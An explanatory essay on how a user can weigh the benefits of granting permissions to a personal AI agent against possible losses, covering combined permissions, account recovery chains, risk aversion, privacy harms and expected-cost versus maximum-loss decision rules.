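Two permissions that each pass the test alone can fail it together. Suppose that reading email is worth $10 a month and a leak would cost $1,000, and that reading text messages has the same benefit and cost. Each permission breaks even at a 1% monthly chance of a leak. But the user's bank resets the password for anyone who has both an emailed link and a texted code, so an attacker who controls an agent with both permissions can also take the $8,000 in the account.

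Together, the two permissions provide $20 of help a month but could lead to a $10,000 loss, so the break-even chance of an attacker taking over the agent drops to 0.2% a month. If the real chance were 0.5%, a person would lose an average of $5 a month for $10 of help with either permission alone, and $50 for $20 of help with both.

When a new permission increases the possible loss, the user should count the whole increase against that permission. If the agent already has access to email, adding text messages brings another $10 of benefit but adds $9,000 to the possible loss, so it is worth doing only if the chance of that loss is below 1 in 900. Moving the bank's codes to an app that the agent can't open would remove most of the added loss and let the user keep both permissions.

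Permissions can also be more useful in combination. An agent that can read a calendar and send email can arrange a meeting, but with only one of those permissions it can do only part of the job. In that case it is fairer to judge the two together.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) warns about the same problem in organisations, where each permission may look harmless on its own. An agent with no access to sensitive data may also be able to approve someone else's access to it. At home, an agent without the bank password could still approve a login request that appears on the user's computer.

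A user can find these combinations by listing the accounts whose loss would be serious and writing down every way into each one. *User Account Access Graphs* introduces a formal version of this list, a diagram of the links between a person's accounts, passwords and devices. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (2024) uses such diagrams to score real accounts. The score depends on the hardest item to obtain when a login needs several at once, and on the easiest when any one of them is enough. A bank account that normally needs an app code is therefore no safer than the owner's inbox if an emailed link alone can recover it.

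Most people would learn something from making the list. Participants in *How Do Users Chain Email Accounts Together?* (2021) were often unaware of the links between their own accounts, and some discovered recovery routes they weren't happy with. The study also found loops of email accounts that could each recover the next, so someone who got into one could easily reach another. Crabb, Radomirović and colleagues, who mapped 20 people's accounts, argue that general advice can't easily fix such problems because everyone's links are different. A published risk rating for "email access" has the same weakness, because it can't account for what a particular inbox gives access to.

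### Losses that are hard to put in the sum

Under the basic formula, a 1% chance of losing $8,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $80. That is reasonable for someone with plenty of savings, but not for someone who needs the $8,000 for rent. Economists have long accounted for this by assuming that each extra dollar matters less the more money a person has, an idea that Hertwig and colleagues trace to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli.

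One common version measures well-being by the logarithm of a person's wealth. For the same $10 benefit and $8,000 loss, it gives these break-even figures:

| The user's total savings | Break-even chance per month |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | About 1 in 830 |
| $10,000 | About 1 in 1,600 |
| $8,100 | About 1 in 3,500 |

The logarithm is only one possible choice, and it doesn't account for the effects of an eviction or a missed loan payment. But it shows that the ordinary break-even allows far too much risk for someone who would have almost nothing left.

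Other harms have no obvious price. People struggle to say, for example, what they would pay to stop a stranger from reading their medical letters. Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein conclude in their research review, *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information*, that people are unsure both what will follow from a privacy decision and how much they would mind. People's concern about privacy also changes with the situation, and companies can influence it, so the figure someone chooses today might be quite different next week.

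It can help to divide the benefit of a permission by the probability of harm, which gives the largest loss the benefit would justify risking. If letting an agent read the inbox is worth $5 a month and the user guesses that the chance of a leak each month is 1 in 1,000, the permission is worthwhile only if a leak would be less bad than losing $5,000. Many people can make that comparison even if they couldn't have put a price on a leak themselves. Because the probability is a guess, it is worth repeating the calculation with 1 in 100, which lowers the figure to $500.

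A permission can also take up other people's time. Herley describes a spam campaign that sent 350 million messages and made $2,731 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds to deal with, recipients lost time worth about $28,000, about ten times what the spammer earned. A personal agent sends far fewer messages, but they can also waste recipients' time. If each of the 60 automatic replies took 15 seconds longer to read because it was vague or unnecessary, recipients would lose time worth $3.75 a month, which would offset most of the $5 the sender gained.

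A leak can also expose what friends and relatives wrote. If 100 of them would each pay $20 to keep their messages private, that adds $2,000 to the loss, although the user would never pay it. Users who care about these people should include the amount. They can't ask all their contacts, but they can at least avoid connecting an inbox that holds someone else's secrets.

### Expected cost or maximum loss?

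A user can turn these figures into a decision in two ways. Under an expected-cost rule, the user grants any permission whose benefit is larger than its average losses. Wang's view that the decision depends on "whether the value justifies the risk" is close to this rule. Under a maximum-loss rule, the user chooses an amount they could lose without serious trouble and refuses any permission that could cost more, however unlikely that loss is. Mowshowitz's early advice about OpenClaw was a maximum-loss rule.

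The best argument for judging a permission by its expected cost is that precautions take time too. Herley calculates that if 1% of people fall victim to an attack each year and each spends ten hours clearing up, a precaution that takes everyone more than about one second a day uses more time than it saves. On this view, people who ignore tedious security advice are often being sensible.

Herley's conclusion relied partly on banks refunding nearly all stolen money. In 2009 he quoted a Wells Fargo guarantee to cover everything taken by someone the customer hadn't authorised. The bank's current terms treat an agent's transactions as authorised, so the customer may bear the loss, and the same reasoning can then favour caution. Checking ten requests a day takes about eight hours a year, and that time is worth about $120. If checking reliably prevented an $8,000 loss, it would be worthwhile once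 the risk of that loss reached 1.5% a year.

A maximum-loss rule doesn't require the user to guess the probability of a loss. Doubt about that probability makes a risky permission look worse even under the expected-cost rule. Suppose someone thinks the monthly chance of losing the $8,000 is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The average of the two is about 1 in 200, so the login carries an expected loss of about $40 a month for $10 of help. A guess in between, such as 1 in 1,000, would put the expected loss at $8 and wrongly make the login look worthwhile. Giving rare events extra weight isn't an error of judgement if the weight reflects real doubt about the odds, though Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020) note in *What are we weighting for?* that researchers typically call it one.

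People seem to become more cautious when they don't know the odds of a leak. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 610 people could take a basket of products worth 20 coins, or give an AI system some personal data and get one worth 35. The data might then leak to a pricing algorithm, which would cost them 30 coins. Using the AI gained them 15 coins, so on average it paid off only if the chance of a leak was below 50%.

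When people knew that the chance of a loss was 30%, about half used the AI, whether the loss came from a data leak or from a lottery in which nothing leaked. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 56% used the AI in the lottery version, compared with 42% if a leak would expose their preferences and 34% if it would expose their age, gender and income. Even a 50% chance only reached the break-even point, so nobody had a financial reason to refuse.

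Erlei and colleagues think that people dislike leaks for reasons other than money, and that vague odds may have led them to expect the worst. The 15 coins were worth only 30 cents, so people may behave differently when an agent saves them hours. They would be in a similar position to people in the experiment, but nobody can tell them that the odds of a leak are between 10% and 50%. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* that privacy choices that look inconsistent are what one would expect from people with incomplete information. People in the experiment were willing to pay for better information. Those who had used the AI bid an average of 17.7 coins for a label that would rule out a leak next time, although it could save them at most 15.

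Each rule also handles some cases badly. A maximum-loss rule set at $500 would allow a $100 card even if the agent wasted the full $100 every five months, which would cost the user $20 a month for $10 of help. The user would soon notice such frequent losses. An expected-cost rule, by contrast, can allow a permission that ruins the user, who may get no warning first.

It therefore makes sense to apply the maximum-loss rule first, then use expected cost to choose among the permissions that pass. The limit has to cover everything the agent can reach, because five permissions that could each lead to a $500 loss could together lead to a $2,500 loss at once.

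A user can also estimate what the maximum-loss rule costs. Suppose the true chance of losing the $8,000 is only 1 in 5,000 a month, much lower than the user feared. The bank login would then be worth $10 minus $1.60 in expected losses, or $8.40 a month. At the same odds, a spare account that holds $500 and handles only four-fifths of the jobs would be worth $8 minus 10 cents, or $7.90 a month. Following the rule and using the spare account would therefore cost the user 50 cents a month.
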